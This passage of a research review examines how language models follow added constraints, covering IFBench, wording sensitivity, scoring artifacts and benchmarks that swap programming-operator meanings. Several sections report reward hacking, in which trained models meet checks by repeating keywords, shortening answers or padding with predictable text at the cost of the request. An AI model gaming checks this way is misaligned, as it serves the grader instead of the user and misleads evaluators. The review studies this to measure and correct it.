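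The leading models might not do as well on a new set of constraints. IFBench's 58 constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them or on close imitations. A high score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the same score would have been when the benchmark was new.

### Constraints met at the expense of the task

Training on constraint checks can also make a model worse at answering the request. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B this way, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the quality of responses to ordinary requests. Its scores on three tests of maths, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points, so it had mostly kept those abilities.

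One of their prompts was a question about what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, with added requirements about length, keywords and highlighted text. An over-trained model replied by repeating the keywords in bold over and over. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its trainers wanted.

Responses can also become much shorter. When Goldstein and colleagues trained on IFTrain, the median length of responses to their validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390.

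Leading models from 2026 show signs of the same problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the request alone with a full explanation that three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00 for quality. Across the models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, though all did well on the requests alone. A model can therefore rank low on IFBench partly because it prioritises the request over the added constraints.

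The same researchers trained five configurations of small models, rewarding them only for meeting constraints. On average, IFBench scores rose from 26.98 to 44.93 and quality ratings fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Some loss of quality is to be expected when a model follows a constraint, because the judge rates the response against the request without its constraint. For example, a summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet is unlikely to be good. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints both before and after training, so following the constraints can't explain all of the loss.

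Both groups tried to fix the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added a general preference reward model to judge whether a response answers the prompt. A response that met some of its constraints gained 1 reward point if this model scored it above 7, and lost 0.5 otherwise.

The remedy from Yoon and colleagues, called CALIF, needs no second model to act as judge. It uses the model as it was before this training to calculate how probable a response is, given the request without its constraints:

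L = (sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

A string of keywords gets a low L because it is an unlikely answer to the request. The earlier model's response to the full prompt sets a lower limit, and its response to the request alone usually sets a higher one. A new response with an L between the limits gets its constraint reward, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint. It gets only the constraint reward if its L is below the lower limit, and nothing if its L is above the upper limit.

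The upper limit guards against a different form of reward hacking. When the researchers simply gave a larger bonus for a higher L, a small model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is very predictable. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating dropped from 3.98 to 1.91.

| Training | IFBench, before and after | Broader measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
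| Pyatkin and colleagues, constraints only | 25.5 → 44.6 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 21.3 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues, with preference reward | 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 31.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues, constraints only | 26.98 → 44.93 | Quality out of 10: 4.51 → 2.96 |
| Yoon and colleagues, CALIF | 26.98 → 34.64 | Quality out of 10: 4.51 → 4.59 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, IFTrain | 27.0 → 43.0 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 37.4 |
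| Goldstein and colleagues, LIFT-Train | 27.0 → 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 40.1 |

AdvancedIF, in the last two rows, grades responses against lists of criteria written by experts. In each pair of rows, the training that preserved the score on the broader measure produced a much smaller gain on IFBench. The gain fell from 19 points to 4.5 with the preference reward, and from 18 to 7.7 with CALIF. The runs also differed in other ways, but a good part of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints probably came from neglecting the request, which makes many constraints easier to meet.

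Defenders of the coverage view can reply that this loss is a failure of coverage, since the training rewarded meeting constraints but not doing the task. Some results support them. CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores on three broader tests of instruction following, while training on constraints alone improved 14. Peng and colleagues' two-checker training raised their Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, although that model had not yet had preference training and had a lot of room to improve.

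### How much of technical work these constraints cover

Most of the constraints in IFEval and IFBench concern the form of a response, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, whereas technical instructions often govern the work itself, such as calling one tool only if another returns an error. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a test built from 707 instructions in 50 real applications. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. Besides formatting, the constraints cover how to use software tools, what to do under particular conditions, and what to avoid for safety.

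IFBench includes a few constraints that could come from technical work, such as writing dates as year, month and day or producing comma-separated data with a set number of rows. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that others may seem unnatural, and that programs can't easily verify many of the constraints people use. But a program can check an answer to the device manual's F = 2C + 30 as easily as it can count words. IFTrain has no constraint of that kind, so the gains from training on it are little evidence of whether the model would convert 40°C to 110°F, using the manual's formula, or to 104°F, using the standard one.

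## The view that tests overstate the problem

Sceptics of the habit and coverage views think many reported failures come from the tests. Suppose a user words the device-manual question in two ways, and the model answers "110" to one and "The display will read one hundred and ten" to the other. A grading program that searches for the digits will mark the second answer wrong, and the result will count as brittleness. Tests can also overstate brittleness when a rewritten prompt is ambiguous, when a model occasionally fails whatever the wording, or when the task was too hard for the model to begin with.

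### Correct answers that the scoring missed

Sceptics question evidence such as the drop of 2.2 to 5.6 points that Sun and colleagues measured in 2023. The 36 students wrote 319 instructions, covering MMLU and 18 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The losses were uneven. Four of the five models changed by less than a point on MMLU, but the two versions of Alpaca, an early tuned model, lost 14.0 and 15.7 points at sorting texts into several categories.

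The scoring method could explain some of this. The researchers took the permitted answer that the model scored highest as its choice, without having the model write a reply. This works if the model is about to write one of those answers. If a new instruction makes it more inclined to begin with "The best category is", the scores are for words it was not going to write next, and the highest-scoring answer may not match the one it would have reached. Sun and colleagues report that their method usually gives the same accuracy as looking for an exact match, but an exact match would also miss a correct reply that was worded differently.

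Oddly, they also found that on seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with an instruction for a completely different task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. The wrong instruction came from the model's training and called for the same form of output. It didn't describe the task, but it may have led the model to answer in the form the scoring expected, which would fit this explanation. The result also fits the habit view, since the model apparently worked out the task without the instruction's help.

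In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring explanation directly. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. Four of the models were open, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the models conventionally where they could, and then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same thing as the correct answer.

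On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so with some templates the scoring had lost track of the model's answers altogether. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, and with the judge it fell to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least three points, so the figure is probably a slip for 1.7.)

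Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. In the table, 1 means they always did and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The rankings cover the four open models in the first three rows, another group of four for NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, and all seven models for MATH. The last column comes from a human check of one model per benchmark.

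| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, conventional scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the conventional program already recognises equivalent expressions, such as two forms of the same fraction. The conventional method for NarrativeQA instead counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". Careful programming can evidently match a judge where answers have a strict form.

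Hua and colleagues also applied both scoring methods to an older model, Llama 2 7B, from 2023. Using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Progress in newer models therefore doesn't fully explain why the problem now looks smaller, and some of the losses in older studies, possibly including the one with 319 instructions, may have come from scoring.

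However, a model's average score can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change. For the human check, three students marked the replies to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues take it as evidence of stability that 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These changes largely cancel out in a benchmark average, but they still affect someone who asks a single question.

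The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so random sampling didn't cause the changes. Some of the changes may have other innocent causes. On MATH, the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the template. On GPQA, only 52% of verdicts were constant, but the model, Gemma 2 9B, probably guessed at many of the graduate-level questions, and almost any change to a prompt can alter a guess.

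A lenient judge also works better for testing knowledge than for testing whether a model follows exact instructions. One template specifies a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and the judge accepts any reply that picks the right option. In a technical task the form may be the requirement, for instance when another program has to read the output. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that rewording makes models lose knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether they still follow exact constraints.

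### Ten prompts in a row

The benchmark that Dong and colleagues built from IFEval, called IFEval++, tests constraints themselves. The nine variants in each of its 541 cases are three rephrasings, three versions with a harmless extra requirement that doesn't count towards the score, and three that change the constraint or the task. The score for a case is:

reliable@k = 1 if the responses to all k prompts pass, and 0 otherwise

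The benchmark reports the average over all cases, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the originals to 78.4% on the sets of ten, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, the least reliable model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

A model will score lower when it has to pass ten prompts in a row instead of one, even if wording has no effect. GPT-5 passes 95.9% of single prompts, so if its failures were independent, it would pass about 66% of the sets of ten (0.959^10 ≈ 0.658), a relative fall of 31%. Dong and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it means that GPT-5's smaller actual fall doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to wording. The same calculation predicts that Qwen3-0.6B would pass only 0.4% of the sets, but it passed 22.2%. Failures cluster in the same cases, so a better comparison is how often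 a model passes the same prompt ten times.

An appendix to the paper reports this control for four open models. Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1, where the model picks words at random in proportion to their probability, and counted the prompts that passed every time.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, ten times | Ten different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
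| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repeating one prompt produced about 31% of the total fall for the Llama model and between 52% and 58% for the three Qwen models. The sceptics are therefore right about a large part of the effect, but the remaining 12 to 18 percentage points need another explanation. The control probably overstates the role of chance, since the main experiment used greedy decoding, which does not choose words at random. GPT-5 is not among the four models, so its 18.3% has no control.

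Another of their experiments suggests that chance matters. They let models answer each prompt several times and counted the prompt as passed if any response met the constraints. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B had scored with one. The smaller model could evidently pass many of the prompts it had failed if given another try.

Rewording accounts for only part of what chance doesn't explain. Llama 3.3 70B passed 88.9% of the sets of an original prompt and its three rephrasings, only 3.2 points below its accuracy on the originals alone. GPT-5's scores on sets of four were 90.4% with rephrasings, 88.7% with changed constraints or tasks, and 86.5% with extra requirements. Dong and colleagues suggest that extra and altered requirements make a response harder to plan. If so, some of the failures on those prompts reflect the limits of a model's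 ability rather than brittleness as defined here.

Faulty prompts could add to the total as well. To catch them, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the code of the checking programs and had it look for prompts that didn't match. It caught 898 of 900 deliberately spoiled prompts and 2,997 of another 3,000. Accidental ambiguities may be harder to spot than planted errors. The researchers also argue that GPT-5 couldn't have passed 78.4% of the sets if many prompts were impossible. That is true, but every set that GPT-5 failed could still contain a flawed prompt.

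The results for JSON, a standard data format, give some reason to suspect the test itself. Six leading models passed between 88.8% and 95.3% of the individual JSON prompts, but only 52.9% to 64.7% of the sets. On word counts, the same models ranged from 40.0% of the sets for Qwen3-32B to 88.0% for GPT-5. Models that differ so much on word counts would not usually do almost equally badly on JSON unless the prompts or the check were at fault. However, the percentages are consistent with a total of only 17 JSON sets, and someone would have to read the prompts to find out whether the test is at fault.

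### One word count in several wordings

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these complications by changing only the sentence that states the constraint. They wrote 100 short factual requests and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered each prompt three times. A program counted the words in the whole output. The main results leave out two Gemini models whose saved outputs scored at or near the bottom of the scale.

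| Wording, for a target of eight words | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |

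Chance can't explain differences of this size. When the researchers tested the plain wording again in a second experiment, the models scored 49.2%, almost the same as before. The models scored lower on all four wordings added in that experiment, with the lowest score, 18.7%, on "Use no word count except eight".

The scoring is less likely to explain the failures here than in multiple-choice tests, because the number of words is the requirement. The program counts headings and introductory phrases, so it would fail a correct eight-word answer that began with "Here is your answer:". But such additions can only make a response longer, so they can't explain why the share of responses that were too short rose from 31.5% to 52.1% with the instruction "Avoid exceeding or falling short of eight words".

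To check for ambiguity, Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each of six wordings required an exact number of words. For each wording, at least 90% of the judgments were that it did. All five people agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than eight words" did, yet the models did 12.2 points worse with it than with the plain instruction. Five people is a small sample, but the sentence is hard to misread.

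Sceptics could still object that hardly anyone writes instructions like these, but ordinary rewordings also lowered scores in a further experiment with nine models. The plain wording scored 54.9%, and "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words" scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight", which contains no negation, scored only 36.7%, close to the 33.8% these models scored on "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Negative phrasing is therefore not the whole cause. The length of the sentence and the position of the number seem to matter too, although the experiment didn't vary every feature separately.

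Lack of ability may still be part of the explanation. Even with the plain wording, the models hit the exact length only about half the time, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off. A model that can barely do a task may fail after almost any change to the prompt. The effect was smaller on an easier version of the task. When six of the models had to write between 8 and 12 words, they succeeded 89.4% of the time when told what to do and 80.6% when told what to avoid.

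The researchers also asked the models to use a given keyword exactly once. The same six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with the positive wording and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. In a group of seven, the share of responses that left the keyword out rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with the "avoid" wording. Inability is a poor explanation for this, because any of these models can easily include a word. They may have treated "avoid" as an instruction to avoid the keyword, which would be misgeneralisation.

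The results were reversed for JSON, where the models produced valid JSON with the right fields 13.1% of the time with the positive wording and 20.6% with the "avoid" wording. In nearly all the failures, the program couldn't read the output as JSON. The check covers the complete output, so it would reject correct JSON if the model put it inside a formatted code block, as chatbots often do. The low scores may therefore be due more to the strict check than to an inability to produce the data.

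The audit counts against the sceptics' account of the models, but it supports their complaint that a benchmark ranking based on one fixed wording per constraint may not hold for users who phrase the same constraint differently. Under the plain wording, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of 11 models. When the wording was changed to "Use no word count except eight" and its equivalents for other lengths, it dropped to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. About 24% of model pairs changed order.

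### Constraints taken from a model's own answers

Another reply to the sceptics uses problems that the model has already solved. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models problems in maths, programming and multi-hop question answering, which requires combining several facts. They kept only the problems that a model solved, a restriction similar to Farajidizaji and Raina's. From each successful answer, they derived five constraints that the answer already met, on its method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then added these to the original problem and ran the model again.

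For example, if a model solved a problem with two equations in a 90-word answer, the new prompt would tell it to use two equations and write 90 words. Programs extracted the lengths and keywords, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, described the method, style and structure. The researchers checked 200 of the constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original answer. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of previously solved problems that the model solves again. It ignores whether the model met the constraints, so a model could disregard them and still get full marks.

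No model kept all of its successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 96.7% in maths, 85.0% in question answering and 92.6% in programming. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.3% in maths but only 50.8% in programming, and GLM-Z1-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 38.2% in programming. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The choice of constraints rules out some forms of inability, because the model had already solved each problem once and its solution almost always met the constraints. But one success doesn't prove that the model can solve a problem reliably. If a model solves certain problems only half the time, the ones it happens to solve go into the test, and it would fail about half of them on a second attempt even if changing the prompt had no effect. Writing exactly 90 words on purpose is also harder than producing an answer that happens to have 90.

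Qi and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate these effects. For six models, they reworded the maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. The models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems again, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% when the prompts had constraints. In five of the six models, the loss from rewording was about half or more of the loss that the researchers attribute to constraints, though they call it negligible. For Qwen2.5-14B, rewording lowered the rate by 6.8 points and constraints lowered it by 9.7.

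Some of the remaining loss comes from the kind of scoring that sceptics criticise. Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found two main types. The model either reasoned incorrectly or found the right solution but left out a detail such as a unit, an edge case or the expected format. In maths, models that write out their reasoning often made the second type of error, and in many of those cases a program had rejected a correct answer because of its format. A judge that compared meanings, like the one Hua and colleagues used, would have accepted some of those answers.

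The claim that programming suffers most also needs qualifying. Qi and colleagues base it on the number of models that scored below 60%, which was seven in programming and three in question answering. Averaged over all 21 models, the scores are close, about 68% for programming and 72% for question answering. Five of the six largest or most advanced models lost more in question answering, with GPT-4.1-mini the exception. When the smaller models received only one constraint at a time, they also lost more in question answering on average. Keyword constraints did the most harm in programming, cutting success to 70.0%.

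A further experiment varied the number of required keywords in maths problems from 1 to 16. Eight models included over 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords. These responses would have scored highly on a benchmark like IFEval, so in this respect the usual tests understate the problem.

The same study used models' internal attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next, to compare attention to the constraints in failed and successful answers. In seven models, the constraints received more attention in failed answers, especially near the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that this focus interferes with the reasoning. The link could also run the other way, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may have little else to rely on but the constraints.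 The larger losses in programming and question answering still need the reworded control that the researchers ran in maths, to show how much of those losses the constraints caused.

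## Whether models apply a technical rule that contradicts what they learned

The habit view predicts the most failures on rules like the device manual's, which contradict something the model learned in training. Word limits are a poor test of this because they don't conflict with a well-known rule, and *Inverse IFEval* mostly reversed habits of style. Programming languages are a better test because models have seen vast numbers of programs in which "+" means addition.

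### Why program execution makes a clean test

A person executes a program by hand by going through it line by line and tracking the value of each variable. The rules of the language fix every step, so each program has one correct result, which ordinary software can compute. Testers can put the complete rules in the prompt, so that the model needs no other information about the language. They can also change a rule while the code still looks normal. For example, 7 + 2 looks the same whether the prompt defines + as addition or subtraction.

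Real software sometimes changes what a familiar operator means. Python, C++ and several other languages let a programmer give "+" a new meaning for a particular type of object. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short Python example in which adding 10 and 3 produces 7.

### The language, the rules and the three tasks

The benchmark PLSemanticsBench uses a miniature version of the C language called C*. C* has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else branches and while loops, but no functions. The benchmark's programs come in three sets.

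| Program set | Programs | Median lines | Median steps executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 162 | 19 | 20 |
| Translated by a language model | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Randomly generated | 165 | 794 | 190 |

The researchers adapted the first set by hand from C++ solutions to coding exercises, and replaced meaningful variable names with random ones. Qwen2.5 32B translated the second set from solutions to programming-contest problems. A fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid programs, produced the third.

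The prompt gives the rules of C* in one of two established notations. Small-step operational semantics uses 78 rules, each covering a tiny operation such as evaluating the left side of an addition, while the K framework uses 36 because it merges many of these operations. Before the main test, the researchers had the models match rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options per question. Most models scored close to 100%, so later failures probably don't come from misreading the notation.

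An invented program of two lines shows what the models had to do:

```
int x;
x = (7 + 2);
```

Each row of the table is one small-step rule.

| Step | Standard rules | "+" and "-" exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Declare x | x is 0 | x is 0 |
| Turn to the right-hand side of the assignment | x is 0 | x is 0 |
| Work out 7 + 2 | Result 9, x is still 0 | Result 5, x is still 0 |
| Store the result | x is 9 | x is 5 |

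The final-state task asks only for each variable's final value, here 9 or 5. The rule task takes one statement, such as the second line, and asks for the ordered list of rules needed to execute it. That list has three rules in small-step notation and two in K. The researchers chose or edited these statements so that the model has almost no changing values to track. The full-trace task asks for every rule in order and the value of every variable after each one. In all three tasks, an answer counts only if it is completely right.

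### Swapped operators and unfamiliar symbols

Thimmaiah and colleagues altered the rules in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of 12 operators in pairs, such as "+" with "-", "*" with "/", and "<" with ">". The second replaces all 20 operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an old alphabet that models rarely encounter.

Suppose a second edition of the device manual calls the scale Q instead of F, so the formula is Q = 2C + 30. No familiar formula for Q competes with it. If a model answers 110 for Q but 104 for F, it can apply the formula, and the name F must have triggered the Fahrenheit conversion it had learned. A model that gets both wrong has trouble applying a formula from the page at all. Swapped operators conflict with what the model has learned, as F does, while unfamiliar symbols, like Q, have no learned meaning to conflict with. A larger drop in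 performance on swapped operators therefore points to interference from prior learning, while similar drops on both point to a general weakness in applying rules.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the programs' text changed along with the rules. In one place it describes the text as identical under both sets of rules. But its prompt templates have a slot for whichever symbol currently means addition, which suggests that the researchers rewrote the programs to perform the same calculations as before. If the text stayed the same, a loop that starts at i = 1 and repeats while i <= 8 would run eight times under the standard rules and not at all after the swap, so the swapped program would be easier. If the researchers rewrote the programs, both versions take the same work and the scores are directly comparable.

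### Results on short programs

The study covered 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which each model got every final value right, first with the K rules and then with the small-step rules. The last four models don't reason at length by default, and their figures come from prompts that told them to explain their steps before answering.

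| Model | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 88 / 89 | 2 / 2 | 58 / 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 81 / 58 | 2 / 2 | 40 / 29 |
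| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77 / 69 | 8 / 3 | 56 / 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 / 68 | 2 / 4 | 48 / 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 / 65 | 2 / 3 | 38 / 27 |

The paper's abstract reports scores of up to 90% under standard rules and falls of 40 to 60 points, but in the full results three models reached 100% and one fell by 92 points.

High scores under standard rules are weak evidence that a model is following the rules in its prompt, because the models had already learned how C works. GPT-5-mini got all of these programs right with no rules in the prompt. Only the altered rules test whether a model uses the rules it is given.

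The swap lowered scores by an average of 57 points with the K rules and 59 with the small-step rules, while the unfamiliar symbols lowered them by about 22 and 20. The swap lowered scores more in 21 of the 22 comparisons, even though it changed fewer symbols. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the K rules, where both losses were small. These results favour the habit view. The Llama 70B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output worked out 58% of the programs written in an alphabet it had hardly seen, but only 2% of those that used familiar operators in new roles.

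Habit doesn't explain why the models lost about 20 points on unfamiliar symbols, since those symbols have no competing learned meaning. The coverage view would predict this smaller loss. Longer prompts could also cause it, because models read text in pieces called tokens and a rare letter can take up several of them. The researchers checked this by rerunning GPT-4o-mini with new symbols that took one token each. Its accuracy didn't improve, and with small-step rules and written reasoning it fell from 21.8% to 19.3%. That seems to rule out token length for this model, but GPT-4o-mini was one of the weakest in the study. Its baseline with the K rules and written reasoning was also only 18.1% in this check, against 38% in the table above.

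The comparison of losses is indirect evidence of habit. Counting how many wrong answers would be correct under the ordinary meanings would be a more direct test. Lin and colleagues did this when they scored Sokoban moves by the old names, but Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report such a count.

Their scoring can also make occasional lapses look like complete failure. A model that reverts to the ordinary meaning at one operator in ten would get a program with ten swapped operators right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), if each operator affected the result. When the researchers scored individual variables instead of whole programs, the same Llama 70B model got about a third of them right after the swap. Some of those variables may not have depended on a swapped operator, so the true rate of rule-following is probably between the two scores.

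QwQ 32B solved 71% of the swapped programs when the prompt gave the rules in K and 7% when it gave them in small-step notation. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, solving 63% against 41% with K. Both notations define the same language, so switching between them only rewords the rules, and the gaps show severe brittleness. The habit of reading "+" as addition is equally strong with either notation, so the way a rule is written must affect whether a model can overcome that habit.

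### Longer programs, rule lists and full traces

The swap barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on short programs but greatly reduced it on long ones. On the randomly generated set, the model got 69% right under the standard rules. After the swap, it got 26% with the K rules and 39% with the small-step rules. With the unfamiliar symbols, it got 49% and 47%, respectively. GPT-5-mini, using small-step rules, fell from 55% to 17% after the swap and to 23% with the unfamiliar symbols.

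On these programs, the swap still lowers performance somewhat further, but the models have great difficulty applying new rules throughout a long program even when the rules don't conflict with what they learned. Prompt length may add to the difficulty, since the unfamiliar symbols roughly doubled the programs' median length, from 9,183 to 19,016 tokens. The one-token check doesn't rule this out, because it used only the human-written set.

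On the rule task, the two alterations lowered scores by almost the same amount. With the K rules, the average score of the same 11 models fell by 15 points after the swap and by 14 with the unfamiliar symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues attribute the failures under the swap to learned meanings, but by the logic of their own comparison, such similar losses suggest that the models are weak at applying rules. Learned meanings may also interfere less in this task, because a model can find the rule for "+" by looking for "+" in the list, without working out that the rule now subtracts.

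Full traces were hard under any rules. Only four of the 11 models got any of them completely right, even on the human-written programs, and the best score was 35%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with small-step rules. It scored 35% under both alterations and 32% under the standard rules, so a conflict with what it had learned can't explain the low score. The number of steps is a likelier cause. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would get about 36% of 20-step traces completely right. Conflict did seem to matter for o3-mini, whose score with the K rules fell from 19% to 3% after the swap, but only to 13% with the unfamiliar symbols.

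### The 2023 test with swapped Python names

An earlier test of this kind produced a much bleaker result. Python allows a programmer to exchange the names of two built-in functions in a single line:

```
len, print = print, len
```

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) used a line of Python that swaps the names of two built-in functions. Normally "len" gives the length of something and "print" displays it, but after they are swapped, each name does the other's job. The researchers took 1,000 Python functions from public code on GitHub, each of which used at least two built-in functions, and put a swap line above each function's opening line and description. They then compared two completions of each function, the original code, which ignored the swap, and a version that used the exchanged names correctly.

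The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the two completions, without having it write an answer, and counted the model as right if the correct completion had the higher probability. Every model in the main experiment gave the wrong completion the higher probability every time.

With accuracy already at zero, larger models could do worse only by assigning more probability to the wrong code. This happened in three families of models: Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In each, the correlation between size and loss (both on logarithmic scales) was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper's title is broader than its results, because size made little difference to two other families, Google's FLAN-T5 and the Python-only version of Salesforce's CodeGen. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, although only two Codex models were available.

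The design also made the task hard for reasons unrelated to following rules. Many of the models were base models, and hardly anyone writes a program that begins by swapping "len" and "print". Some models may also have seen the wrong completion word for word in training, since it was real code from popular repositories, while the correct completion was new.

A second experiment addressed some of this by showing chat models both versions and asking which was correct. Two Claude models chose the right one 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The errors therefore came less from confusion about the code than from a consistent bias towards the familiar version, as expected from instruction misgeneralisation.

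### Redefinitions and models released in 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 98% on short programs with swapped operators, so a model can now override a strong prior of this kind. PLSemanticsBench isn't directly comparable to the 2023 test, because it supplies a complete set of rules and the best models tested on it reason before they answer. But the 2023 result no longer supports the claim that language models in general can't override such priors.

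The closest evidence for models released in 2026 concerns words and symbols rather than programs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, included one that redefined a familiar term and then asked a simple question about it. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows the redefinition, and 3, the first digit of π's usual value. Every series of models beat chance at its smallest size, but more than half did no better than chance at their largest.

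Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave 1,244 of these items to newer models. GPT-6 Astra followed the redefinition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, which shows that they still had the prior and could override it when given a redefinition.

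DeepSeek's result shows that some recent models still have the problem. The near-perfect GPT scores also have limits, because developers may have trained on the items, which have been public since 2023, and each item requires the new meaning only once or twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at executing long programs, which requires applying the new rules dozens of times.

The same work includes a comparison similar to the one between swapped and unfamiliar symbols. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked questions about them without giving the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions wrong when the term was a common word with a new meaning, 12.7% when it was an invented word, and 4.2% when it was a word in its usual sense. The order fits the habit view, but the test can't show whether the model would disobey a definition, because it wasn't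 given any. It does show how strongly a familiar word influences the model's guesses.

Supplying the definition removed most of the errors, raising the accuracy of V4 Flash, an earlier DeepSeek model, from 69.9% to 96.6% on 761 of these questions. V4.1 Flash did far worse on the redefinition items, perhaps because a restaurant might really give a common word a special meaning, while setting π to 462 is unrealistic. The gap could also be due to differences in the questions and model versions. On questions about real commercial contracts, the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since two models checked 20 of the contract questions and both supported the stored answer on only 13.

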